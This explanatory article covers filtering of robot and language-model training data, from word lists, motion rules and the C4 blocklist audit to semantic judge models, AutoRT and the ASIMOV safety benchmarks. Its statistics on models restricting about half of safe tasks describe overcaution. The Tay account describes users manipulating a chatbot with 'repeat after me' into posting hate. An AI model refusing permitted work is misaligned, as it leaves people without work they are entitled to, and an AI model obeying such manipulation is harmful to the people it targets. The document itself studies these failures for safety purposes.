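# Filtering the training data of learning robots: keyword filters, semantic filters and the loss of diversity

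## What a learning robot learns from, and where a filter can act

A learning robot gets its behaviour from data or experience rather than from rules written by a programmer. It learns from people's demonstrations and corrections and from its own practice, and it is increasingly built on models trained on text and images from the web. Some of this material is harmful, and data filtering is the attempt to find and remove it before training starts. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as harmful and in removing it without discarding too much else.

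The most commonly cited case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to the AI Incident Database, its engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and some material by professional comedians. They meant it to keep learning from the people who talked to it. Some users soon found that the words "repeat after me" made Tay post whatever came next, and others steered it into agreeing with hateful remarks. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after the launch, when it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

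Microsoft had described Tay's starting data as "modeled, cleaned and filtered", but the same cleaning apparently did not extend to what Tay learned from users afterwards, as CNN (2016) reported. The abuse came in through this later data. CNRS News' *Trusting Artificial Intelligence* concluded that nobody can anticipate every bias of a system that keeps learning after its release. This is a particular problem for filters, because someone has to write them beforehand.

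How much Tay learned is less clear than most retellings suggest. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* pointed out that some users had ordered the bot to repeat slurs word for word. Tay may not have learned anything from those exchanges, and no filter on its training data would have stopped it from repeating the slurs. Tay also wrote offensive posts without being told what to say. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay denied it, and that reply could have come from its starting data as easily as from users.

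Tay was a software robot, or softbot, a program that acts by itself in a digital setting and has no body. Ten years before Tay, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) argued in *Learning robots and human responsibility* that problems with learning robots bear on softbots too, because engineers often use the same learning methods for both. For the same reason, problems with softbots bear on robots, and the link has become closer now that developers build many robot controllers on models of language and images. A robot can also cause physical injuries, such as burns, which can't be deleted as Microsoft could delete Tay's tweets.

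Today's large robot policies have an advantage over Tay, which learned live from strangers. They mostly train on stored data, which their developers have at least had the chance to inspect. But Jiménez Schlegl, in *Learning in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, expects home robots to learn from their immediate surroundings, including the household's prejudices, unless someone can build "ethical firewalls" into the software.

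### Six sources of behaviour

Training produces a policy: the learned rule that turns what the robot perceives into its next action. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as a conditional probability π(A | o). The observation o bundles camera images, a language instruction and the robot's readings of its own joints, and A is a short run of upcoming actions. The simplest way to obtain a policy is behaviour cloning. People record demonstrations, usually by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the policy's parameters θ until the recorded actions become probable:

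$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{(o,A)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(A \mid o)$$

Here D is the set of recorded pairs of observation and action. The formula has no term for whether an action was wise or safe, so a careless movement in D counts as much as a careful one. A data filter can only remove terms from the sum.

Behaviour cloning on demonstrations is only part of the picture by late 2026. A robot may learn from any of these:

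- Demonstrations, the most direct source and an expensive one. Google's RT-1 policy took 17 months and 13 robots for roughly 130,000 episodes, according to He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* Later collections are much larger, about 10,000 hours for the policy π0.
- The robot's own trials. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, let a policy attempt laundry folding, box assembly and espresso making, labelled each attempt by its outcome, had experts take over to correct some mistakes, and trained on all of it, failures included. On some of the hardest tasks this more than doubled the robot's throughput.
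- Human video, much of it from head-worn cameras. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 drew on 20,000 hours. Most such video carries no robot action labels, as *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes, so training needs a further step that maps human movement to robot commands.
- Simulation, where failures hurt nobody. Qwen-VLA, a model for both handling objects and navigating, used 7.2 million simulated trajectories.
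- Instructions from users. A system named Hi Robot accepts open-ended requests and corrections in the middle of a task. These steer the robot at that moment, and they become training data only if a developer stores them and trains on them later.
- Web text and images. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a model already trained on images and text, often from the web. A robotics group that starts from such a model inherits whatever screening its makers did or failed to do.

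The video inventory for *CausalWM* (2026), a model that predicts how a scene will change, comes to about 31,000 hours from 20 families of sources. One person watching around the clock would need three and a half years to view it all, so any filter at this scale has to be largely automatic.

The sources also differ in how much they affect the robot. Kadam and Parsa report an experiment in which the developers of the policy π0.5 left out one data source at a time. Data from other robots and other environments mattered a good deal for performance in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. The experiment tested the robots' competence, so it leaves open whether web text can give a robot a harmful habit.

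### Why testing the robot is not enough

Training a robot on unscreened data and testing it afterwards may not be safe. Marino and Tamburrini argue that a finite set of examples does not let anyone predict what a learning robot will do.

"Probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning is one of the more demanding standards in learning theory. A problem meets it if a learner with reasonable computing resources can use randomly drawn examples to get as close as one likes to the right rule, with as high a probability as one likes. Some simply stated problems provably fail this standard. The theory also assumes error-free examples and a well-defined right rule, and it is hard to say what the exact rule for recognising a tiger in a photograph would be. Even where the guarantee holds, it limits how often the learner is wrong but not how badly, so the rare errors may be disastrous.

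In practice, engineers test the robot on examples held back from training. A good result is evidence only if those examples are representative of what the robot will meet, and Marino and Tamburrini argue that this assumption is about as hard to justify as induction itself. A data filter conflicts with the assumption because, by design, it makes the training set less like the world. If engineers run the same filter over the test set, the test no longer covers the situations that the filter removed.

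None of this excuses the maker. Marino and Tamburrini compare liability for a learning robot to that of parents, pet owners and factory owners, who may have to pay for damage even if they did not control every step that led to it. The maker therefore has a practical reason to examine what the robot learns from.

### What a data filter does, and how to score it

A data filter is a function f that takes an item x from the dataset D and returns "keep" or "remove". The policy then trains on the set {x ∈ D : f(x) = keep}. An item can be a sentence, a web page, a video, a whole demonstration or a single frame. A filter that works on whole demonstrations has to discard two minutes of good data to remove one bad second. The filter's decision may depend only on the item's form, as with a list of banned words, or on its meaning.

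Either way it can go wrong in two directions.

| | Filter removes the item | Filter keeps the item |
|---|---|---|
| Item is harmful | correct removal | false negative |
| Item is harmless or useful | false positive | correct keep |

Recall is the share of all harmful items that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed items that really were harmful.

A filter's precision is low when harmful items are rare. Suppose a million items include 1,000 harmful ones, and a filter catches 99% of these while wrongly removing 1% of the rest. It removes 990 harmful items and 9,990 harmless ones, and leaves ten harmful items in the data. Its recall is 99%, but its precision is 9%.

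Precision and recall can also be used to measure any judgement of danger. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, asked the language model GPT-4o which arrangements of objects a robot should avoid, such as a cup of water above a laptop, and compared its answers with a list of more than 50 correct constraints. Asking for all the constraints in one prompt gave 29% precision and 78% recall. Asking about each pair of objects separately raised these to 60% and 99%. The model then missed only about 1% of the dangers on the researchers' list, but 40% of the dangers it gave were not on that list. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team adjusted the final prompt until it did well enough on the validation data.

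Harmful demonstrations also need to be distinguished from badly performed ones. Much of what roboticists call filtering is curation, which means choosing training demonstrations to improve the policy. *Ego Guidance* (2026) kept 66% of DROID, a public collection of robot demonstrations, by selecting episodes that succeeded, contained movement and had valid labels. *SiMDex* (2026) cut its demonstrations by about half, to 12.4 hours, and the discarded part came mostly from early sessions in which the operators were still learning to steer the robot. Neither filter was meant to guard against malice. A filter for quality would reject a clumsy but harmless attempt to stack cups and keep a recording of someone smoothly pouring bleach into a drinking glass.

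### Filters that act after training

Unlike a filter on training data, an output filter checks what a trained system is about to say or do and can block or replace it. Tay had a crude one, which made it give safe, canned answers on a few topics, such as the police killing of Eric Garner.

A run-time safety filter works on motion. In the system that Brunke and colleagues built, cameras supply a three-dimensional map of the labelled objects around a robot arm, and the language model lists the dangerous relations between those objects and whatever the arm is holding. The software turns each relation into a forbidden region, for instance the space above the laptop. Then, 45 times a second, it takes the commanded joint velocity u_cmd and solves

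$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{cmd}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(q,u) \ge -\alpha(h(q))$$

with an added penalty on tilting when the load could spill. The function h is positive while the arm, at joint position q, is outside the forbidden region, and reaches zero at the edge. The condition limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as the edge comes nearer. A safe command therefore passes almost unchanged, and an unsafe one bends as little as possible.

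When a person used the real arm to steer a cup of water around some books, the arm violated a constraint in 70% of time steps without a filter, in 65% with a filter for collisions and other geometric limits only, and in none with the full system. The zero counts only violations of constraints that the language model had produced, so it would not include a danger missing from that list.

A filter of this kind does not change the policy, which still generates the bad movement, so the movement returns if someone switches the filter off. A data filter, if it works, prevents the robot from learning the movement in the first place. A safety filter can also run while people record the training data. In a small user study by the same team, people recorded demonstrations of moving a bottle with the safety filter running. The share of time in violation fell from 5% to zero, which left no violations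 for a data filter to remove, and people completed 132 runs an hour instead of 120.

### The argument for filtering

The case for screening a robot's training data rests on four premises:

1. What a learning robot does depends on the data it learned from.
2. A filter can recognise harmful items one by one.
3. Removing those items prevents the harmful behaviour.
4. Removing them costs little.

Premise 1 is the safest. *RDGen* (2026) reviews recent robot policies and attributes their ability to generalise to the scale, diversity and quality of the recorded movements, as well as to model size. Jiménez Schlegl likewise regards learning algorithms as neutral in principle and thinks bias enters mainly through the data. The main exception is the reward function, the score that guides a robot learning by trial and error, because a designer writes it and data filters don't affect it.

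The words "one by one" are important in premise 2. Jiménez Schlegl mentions motion recordings made only with adult men, which engineers might later use to design prostheses or rehabilitation robots. The harm comes from the lack of recordings of other people, not from any single recording, and a filter that removes data cannot supply the missing ones.

Premise 3 can fail even when the filter makes no mistakes. Another source may supply what the filter removed, as Tay's users did. The robot may also combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful action. For example, a policy that has learned to pour water into a glass can pour it over a laptop, though nobody demonstrated that.

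As for premise 4, the damage a filter does depends on which demonstrations it removes as well as how many. Kadam and Parsa note that in the RT-1 experiments the diversity of the data mattered more than its volume, so a filter that removes a few unusual demonstrations may do more damage than one that removes many ordinary ones. Losing volume still matters, because demonstrations take a long time to collect. A filter that discarded a third of RT-1's demonstrations would throw away the equivalent of nearly six months' work by 13 robots.

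## Syntactic filters: screening by form

A syntactic filter accepts or rejects data based only on its form, such as which words a text contains, which site it comes from, how long a recording lasts or how smoothly the robot's arm moves in it. Developers of language models have long used such filters on web text. Filters for robot data work the same way but use measurements instead of words.

### From word list to verdict

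A filter on web text typically works through these steps:

1. Check the site. The software looks up the page's address in a list of blocked sites. A common choice is UT1, which *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes as a collection of lists by theme, such as adult content and gambling, that schools use to control internet access.
2. Check the words in the address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses three word lists for this. A word on the strictest list blocks an address even inside a longer string, a word on the second list only if it stands alone, and words on the third only if two of them occur. The developers kept "ass" off the strictest list because it would have blocked "massachusetts".
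3. Normalise the text. The software puts everything in lower case and strips accents and punctuation, so that "Knife!" and "knife" count as the same word.
4. Match. Whole-word matching finds "poison" but not "poisoned". Matching on the stem finds both, and also finds "poisonous" in a guide to mushrooms.
5. Apply a threshold. If b of a page's n words are on the list, the filter removes the page when b/n > τ. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, set τ at 0.005 for a German language model, so a page of 1,000 words may contain five listed words but not six. Stricter filters remove a page at the first match.

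Lists of blocked sites also catch harmless ones. The RefinedWeb team tested its list of 4.6 million addresses on 832 million pages, and 0.73% of the pages matched. The team then checked every address with more than 4,000 matches and found popular-culture news sites and blogging platforms. These harmless sites numbered fewer than 100 but made up a significant part of what the list removed.

The main attraction of such rules is that they cost almost nothing to run. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes cleaning a collection of 252.6 billion web pages to train a language model. Filters on web addresses removed 2.3 billion of these pages. They took 1.68% of the computing time in a cleaning step that cost about $11,300, so their share was roughly $190. Classifiers that scored the quality of the text took nearly 15 times as long.

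Anyone can also read a word list and object to it. *Fietje* (2024), which describes a Dutch language model, acknowledges that its list includes "zak", an insult that is also the ordinary word for a bag. Because the rules always give the same page the same result, another team can rerun the filter with one rule switched off and see what that rule removed.

### Rules for robot recordings

Developers write rules on the sensor readings and metadata in a robot recording, because its only words are in the task label.

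- Success flags. DROID labels each episode as a success or a failure, and *Cloak* (2026) dropped the failures, about 22% of 95,000 episodes. The same rule would be far more drastic on the real-robot data in *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), where only 23% of 3,118 attempts by trained policies count as successful.
- Episode length. *Physical Words* (2026) starts from cut-offs at the 1st and 99th percentiles and then adjusts them by hand. Before that adjustment, a length rule of this kind flags about 2% of recordings whether or not anything is wrong with them.
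- Idle frames. In *GreenWAM* (2026), a clip counts as idle when more than 70% of its motion values fall below a fifth of the episode's median.
- Jerk and shaking. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration. *Green-VLA* (2026) instead compares the recorded velocity v with a smoothed copy, using the score |v_smooth − v| / (|v_smooth| + |v|). It is zero if smoothing changes nothing and approaches one if the arm mostly trembles.
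- Workspace, contact and force. *Mind2Act World* (2026) keeps a scripted demonstration only if the robot's arms touch neither themselves nor each other. A workspace or force limit likewise compares a recorded position or force with a fixed bound.
- Task labels. *MolmoAct2* (2026) requires at least one valid instruction per episode. Wrong labels are harder to find than missing ones. Green-VLA's developers expect the gripper to go from open to closed to open in a pick-and-place task, so a recording in which it never closes stands out. If the label says "red cup" and the robot picks up the blue one, the pattern is perfect and the error stays.

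The name of a score can be misleading about what it measures. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, analysed one that developers had proposed for assessing demonstrations by the frequencies in their movement. It adds up the squared strength of every frequency in the gripper's recorded positions x_t, and by a standard identity this equals

$$W = T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x_t\|^2$$

where T is the number of samples. Shuffling the positions into random order leaves W unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a smooth path from a jagged one. On one benchmark task it ranked the demonstrations almost exactly by length, with a rank correlation of 0.999. Jerk does depend on the order, though in the same experiments no selection rule significantly beat training on all the data.

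### One rule applied to three episodes

Suppose a developer keeps an episode only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The success flag is "true" and the instruction is not empty.
2. The episode lasts between 5 and 60 seconds.
3. At most half of its frames are idle. Frame t is idle if no joint i moves by 0.001 or more before the next frame:

$$\max_i |j_{t+1,i} - j_{t,i}| < 0.001$$

4. The gripper's jerk never exceeds 50 m/s³. With frames Δt apart, the software estimates it from four successive positions:

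$$J_t = \frac{\|x_{t+3} - 3x_{t+2} + 3x_{t+1} - x_t\|}{\Delta t^3}$$

5. The gripper stays inside a fixed box above the table, and the contact force never exceeds 40 newtons.

The idle cut-off comes from *Practice Makes Policies* (2026). The other limits and the three episodes are invented.

| | A: put a mug on a shelf | B: wipe a table while someone clears it | C: hand a knife to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
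| Success flag and instruction | present | present | present |
| Duration | 12 s | 48 s | 9 s |
| Idle frames | 6% | 58% | 10% |
| Peak jerk | 140 m/s³ | 22 m/s³ | 30 m/s³ |
| Inside the box | yes | yes | yes |
| Peak force | 65 N | 8 N | 5 N |
| Verdict | remove | remove | keep |

The rule correctly removes episode A, in which the arm hit the shelf before it set down the mug. Removing B is a false positive, because the robot stopped whenever a hand was in its way, as a household robot should learn to do. C is a false negative, because the robot held out the knife blade first. The smoothest reach of half a metre in one second, meaning the one with the least total squared jerk, has a peak jerk of 30 m/s³ and a peak speed of 0.94 m/s. A blade can therefore move towards someone at nearly a metre per second and easily pass the jerk test.

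Tuning the limits does not solve this. A speed limit would catch C, but it would also remove quick movements over an empty table and still let through a slow, blade-first hand-over. Practice Makes Policies drops single idle frames instead of whole episodes, which is sensible there because its robot stands still while a model reasons about what to do. Applied to B, the same method would cut out the waiting and keep the wiping, so the policy would train on data in which the robot never appears to stop for anyone.

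### The same errors in text

Word lists also remove harmless text and miss harmful text. A list containing "knife", "kill" and "poison", meant to keep instructions for violence out of a kitchen robot's training data, would remove "rock the knife through the onions" and "kill the process and restart the gripper", where "kill" means to stop a program. It would keep "give the old man a push when he reaches the top stair", which contains no listed word. A longer list would catch more harmful sentences but would also remove more harmless ones.

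Fluency checks don't help much either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a page of randomly generated nonsense that a language filter scored as English with 0.985 confidence.

### The C4 blocklist and its audit

The best-documented case of a word list removing the wrong text is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Its makers built it from an April 2019 web crawl to train the language model T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) explains that they removed every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was first used to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocompletions, a much less demanding job because a missing suggestion hardly affects the user.

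Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the list. The list reduced the corpus from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, a loss of about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. By these figures, removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and kept pages about 430. A rule that removes a page for a single match tends to remove longer pages, because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

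The team then sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics.

The list also affected some groups much more than others. The team used a statistical model to assign each page to the variety of English it most resembled:

| Variety of English | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
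|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The model was trained on tweets and US census data, so these are estimates about language, not counts of authors. The crawl and the other filters had already left very little African American English before the blocklist was applied. Judging by the team's figures, it made up only about one page in a thousand, and the blocklist then removed a large share of those pages.

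The blocklist was more likely to remove pages containing words for sexual orientation than pages containing other identity terms. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36%, respectively, were not offensive or not sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. They recommended against using blocklists on web text at all.

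### What corpus builders did next

The RefinedWeb team was among those that followed that advice. It applied its word lists only to web addresses, not to page text, and gave the loss of legal and medical pages as one reason. It estimated that toxic text was about as common in the resulting dataset as in The Pile, an older collection.

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, removed words such as "asian" and "canadian" from the blocklist so that pages would not be filtered out for naming a group. A small language model trained on the filtered text still did worse than the same model trained on unfiltered text, correctly guessing the last word of a passage 46.2% of the time, compared with 49.0%.

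Many developers moved to classifiers, models trained to score a text for toxicity. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a survey of 55 technical reports, lists four model families that used toxicity classifiers and three that used word lists or similar rules. The reports for ten more, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mention no filter for harmful content, so outsiders cannot audit them as Dodge and colleagues audited C4.

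Word lists are still used, usually in a milder or more limited form. Gold and colleagues used the C4 list in 2026, but chose a ratio so that a single swear word would not remove a page. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the share of pages with listed expressions to decide which whole sites to block, and accepts that this will block many harmless ones. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) filters by address first, then uses a model to judge the content. Address filters now remove little. In a sample from *FLUX* (2026), the site list and three word lists together removed about 0.3% of the tokens.

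The C4 list's bias has also persisted. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) tested four filters on web sentences that mention gender or origin. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the four filters flagged, but they judged only 500 sentences, chosen to include many disagreements between systems, so this figure is not an error rate for the web.

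### What form cannot decide

Better lists and better-chosen limits would reduce some of these errors, but others would remain. Let φ(x) be everything that a filter measures about an item x. If x is harmful, y is harmless and φ(x) = φ(y), the filter must treat them the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. The filter can avoid this error only by measuring something else that distinguishes x from y.

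For a word list, φ is a count of words, so it is the same for "take the knife from the child and give it to the cook" and "take the knife from the cook and give it to the child". A pattern that includes word order could tell these two apart, but every paraphrase would need its own pattern. Word order doesn't help with "pour it into her glass" when only an earlier sentence or the camera image shows what "it" is.

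Rules on movement have the same limit. A workspace bound covers only the gripper's position relative to the robot's base, not what or who is at that position. A robot can slide a pan of hot oil to the edge of the stove with the same path, speed and force whether the kitchen is empty or a toddler is standing beside the stove. Both recordings have the same joint positions and success flag.

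## Semantic filters: screening by meaning

To distinguish the pan of hot oil beside a toddler from the same pan in an empty kitchen, a filter has to take account of what surrounds the movement. A semantic filter attempts this. It gives each item x a score s for how harmful the item is in its context c, and compares the score with a threshold τ:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases}\text{remove} & \text{if } s(x, c; N) \ge \tau \\ \text{keep} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

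The context can include the camera images, the robot's earlier actions and the kind of place it works in. N stands for the norms that define harm. Freestone, in *Semantics in robotics*, argues that a robot cannot infer these norms from its surroundings, because they are conventions of human behaviour. An ornamental mug may look exactly like a drinking mug, and only the household's habits make it the wrong one for coffee. Developers therefore have to supply the norms through labels, examples, written rules or a model trained on human text.

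### Four designs

| Design | Input | What people supply | Score | Removes the item if | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | text, image or recording | many labelled items | estimated probability of harm | the probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5 | labelling; later verdicts are cheap |
| Similarity to examples | the item, turned into a list of numbers | a set of known harmful items | distance to the nearest of them | the distance is below a cut-off | one run of a small model per item |
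| Likelihood test | the start of a text | a few hateful phrases | how likely each phrase is to follow the text | the likelihood exceeds a cut-off | one run of a language model per text and phrase |
| Judge model | the item, its context and written rules | the rules | a verdict, or the probability of "violation" | the verdict is "violation", or the probability exceeds a cut-off | one run of a large model per item |

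Only the classifier needs labels for training, but every design needs some labelled items so that developers can set the threshold and measure errors.

A classifier learns the definition of harm in its labels. Perspective, a public service for rating comments, counts a text as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Polite instructions for pouring bleach into a drinking glass don't fit that definition, so a robot developer needs other labels. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, used 40,000 examples to train two small models to decide whether a robot should go ahead with a task, refuse, ask a question or take precautions. Before training, the larger model chose "go ahead" for 64.7% of the single-image tasks that called for one of the other responses. Training cut this to 7.0%, but the share of safe tasks the model restricted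 rose from 1.9% to 17.4%. It restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks shown as a series of images.

The similarity design relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model, the encoder, assigns to an item so that items with related meanings get similar lists. If developers scale two embeddings u and v to length one, the distance between them depends only on the angle θ:

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

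The distance is zero for identical directions and about 1.41 for perpendicular ones. *AutoRT* (2024), from Google DeepMind, used such distances to measure how varied its robot recordings were. It embedded the first and last images of each episode, sorted earlier episodes into 1,000 clusters, and scored a new episode by its distance to the nearest cluster centre. Larger distances were better because the aim was novelty. A harm filter could use known harmful episodes instead of cluster centres and remove any episode that came too close to one. It would miss a new kind of danger that resembled none of the examples. With this encoder, it would also miss a knife that swung past someone's face halfway through an episode, because the encoder receives only the first and last images.

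Ngo and colleagues built the likelihood test in 2021, when language models were much worse at following written rules. They wrote "trigger phrases" that summed up racist or jingoistic views, attached each phrase t to the beginning of a document d, and had a language model with 1.5 billion parameters calculate how likely the phrase was as a continuation. They removed the document if

$$\max_t \log p(t \mid d) > -4.0$$

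The test relies on a racist sentence being more likely after a racist page than after a recipe. When applied after a word list, it removed another 3.7% of the data, and models trained on the remaining data produced less toxic text. But a racist sentence is also fairly likely after a page that argues against racism. Human evaluators labelled a sample from the top-scoring tenth of documents and found 9% harmful, 6% explaining or opposing harmful views, and 83% harmless. Smaller, cheaper models did not reliably find the harmful pages.

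A judge model is a language or vision-language model that receives the item together with written rules and answers whether the item breaks them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, took the score from the probabilities that the model gave to the answers "True" and "False". In its simplest form this is

$$s = \frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False})}$$

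In a live video test, the score for using a knife on a banana was 0%, and for using it on a hand it was 92%. Developers can change such a filter by editing a sentence, and the model can give a reason for each judgement, but the filter needs a lot of computing. The rules that agreed best with people across the team's tests ran to about 298,000 characters, which the model had to process for every judgement. A version about 24 times shorter did nearly as well, at 82.3% against 84.3%, but even that takes a lot of computing for billions of web pages. Many developers therefore use word lists or other rules that need little computing to choose which items the model judges.

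### AutoRT and its robot constitution

AutoRT, which Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) built at Google DeepMind, used a judge model on real robots. The robots collected their own training data, and the judge screened tasks before they attempted them, so a rejected task never became a recording. The system repeated these steps:

1. The robot drives to a place with objects to handle.
2. A vision-language model describes the scene in words and names five objects.
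3. A language model receives this description and a "robot constitution", and proposes tasks.
4. A language model checks the proposals against the same constitution and a summary of what the robot can do. For each task it either chooses a method (remote control by a person, a scripted picking routine or the learned policy RT-2) or gives a reason for rejection.
5. The software picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it. Each human supervisor watches three to five robots.

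The constitution starts with rules adapted from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people. Safety rules discourage tasks that involve people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. Other rules describe the robot's body, such as its maximum load and its single arm. Some of these rules are much broader than the dangers behind them. For example, a robot that avoids all sharp objects to prevent cuts won't collect any demonstrations of slicing bread.

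Over seven months, 53 robots in four office buildings recorded 77,000 episodes. To test the screening, the team labelled 259 proposed tasks from 64 scenes and found that 31 were unsafe or impossible. The check rejected 17 of these 31 (a recall of 55%), along with 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks (a precision of 38%). In the earlier example of a million items with 1,000 harmful ones, a filter with these error rates would remove about 550 harmful items and 123,000 harmless ones. The check missed 14 bad tasks, all meant for remote control, where the prompt asked for unusually varied tasks. The human operators refused to carry them out.

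The team also set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, such as knives, people and lifelike toy animals. It compared three ways of asking for tasks and three ways of filtering them. The table gives the share of remaining tasks that were safe and feasible:

| Filter | Prompt designed to produce unsafe tasks | Prompt without the constitution | Prompt with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
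| None | 27% | 18% | 70% |
| Without the constitution | 26% | 15% | 67% |
| With the constitution | 87% | 57% | 83% |

Without the constitution, the filter did nothing useful. With it, the filter caught 34 of the 36 bad tasks from the prompt designed to produce them, but only 10 of the 15 from the prompt that already included the constitution, probably because the rules had prevented the obvious mistakes at the proposal stage and left the subtle ones for the filter. Even with the constitution in both the prompt and the filter, 5 of the 30 accepted tasks were bad. The samples are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the constitution made a large difference.

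AutoRT does not show that the screening led to a safer policy. The team added the new recordings to the training data of an earlier policy, RT-1. It then succeeded in 3 of 24 attempts at picking up objects from unfamiliar heights, compared with none before. This test measured competence, and the team did not train a policy on unscreened tasks for comparison.

Much of the later work applies written rules to robots in operation instead of to their training data. In *LEASH* (2026), for example, a robot's planner and three later checks share one safety policy. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports that Google's robot planning model from July 2026 can stop a humanoid when someone comes near and let it resume once the area is clear. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), still forbids using the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare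 or transport. Tests of how well models check a robot's next action are also evidence about how well they check recordings of old ones, and vice versa, because both tasks require judging what an action would do in its setting.

### How well models judge: ASIMOV and its successors

The best-known tests of this ability are the ASIMOV benchmarks. Sermanet and colleagues created the first one in March 2025, largely automatically, because nobody can safely stage thousands of dangerous scenes. One part began with ordinary photographs from robots and head-worn cameras. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make each scene risky, such as adding a small child, and an image generator made the change. The first model then wrote several contexts for the picture, with good and bad instructions for each. Another part began with 338,265 reports of injuries treated in US hospitals in 2023,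 which a model rewrote as situations just before the accident.

The full collection has nearly three million instructions but only 1,140 human labels, all in the part reserved for testing. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 83.6% of the time without any rules and up to 88.8% with a short constitution. Part of that gain may come from the wording of the question, because the researchers asked whether an instruction was "undesirable" when they gave no rules and whether it violated the rules when they gave a constitution. With the three-word constitution "Do no harm", agreement was 86.3%. Detailed rules helped more when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good. Agreement then fell to 33.6% without rules but was still 80.9% with one of the longest constitutions.

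Six months later, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which split the problem into smaller questions. Given a written scene, the leading models of the time correctly named the most likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average. When they had to judge whether a particular action would remove, reduce or increase the danger, or leave it unchanged, the best score was only 74%. A filter on robot data has to make this harder judgement, because a hazardous scene may contain a robot making it safe. GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower on video than on text. When asked to point only at objects that a robot with a given gripper or maximum load could handle, the models broke these limits in 39% to 75% of cases.

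The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). According to the survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), there is still no full test of how quickly real robots react to danger.

More recent models have become better at stopping dangerous tasks but not at allowing safe ones. In November 2026, Cui and colleagues tested sixteen of them on 1,632 tasks in computer-generated scenes. A model passed a task only if it chose the right kind of response, identified the danger and proposed a workable action. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the tasks with a series of images. It never allowed a task that it should have refused, but it restricted 49.2% of the safe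 single-image tasks. A filter that kept only the tasks this model allowed would therefore discard about half of the harmless data in a similar collection.

Some of these scores come from the wording of the instruction rather than the scene. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 50.3% of the single-image tasks with all its inputs and 32.3% without the image. Sermanet and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in their generated items, many of which were recognisable as bad from the text alone, so they added items by hand that can only be judged from the picture, such as "place finger under this". A semantic filter that reacts mainly to alarming words does little more than a keyword filter and is more expensive to run.

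### Why the right label is hard to write

These benchmarks treat the human label as the correct answer, but whether an action is harmful often depends on the circumstances. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the researcher George Pappas gives the example of hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Judging harm is easier for chatbots, which can treat a request for bomb-building instructions as dangerous in almost any context.

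Dual use is a further problem, because the same knowledge can serve good and bad purposes, and no judge can foresee every later use of a recording or a text. Sermanet and colleagues describe a robot that picks up a chainsaw to cut off a table leg, which is desirable for a demolition robot but alarming for a butler clearing the dinner table. Similarly, a written warning never to mix bleach with ammonia also tells the reader how to produce a toxic gas, but a cleaning robot trained without the warning may mix them by accident.

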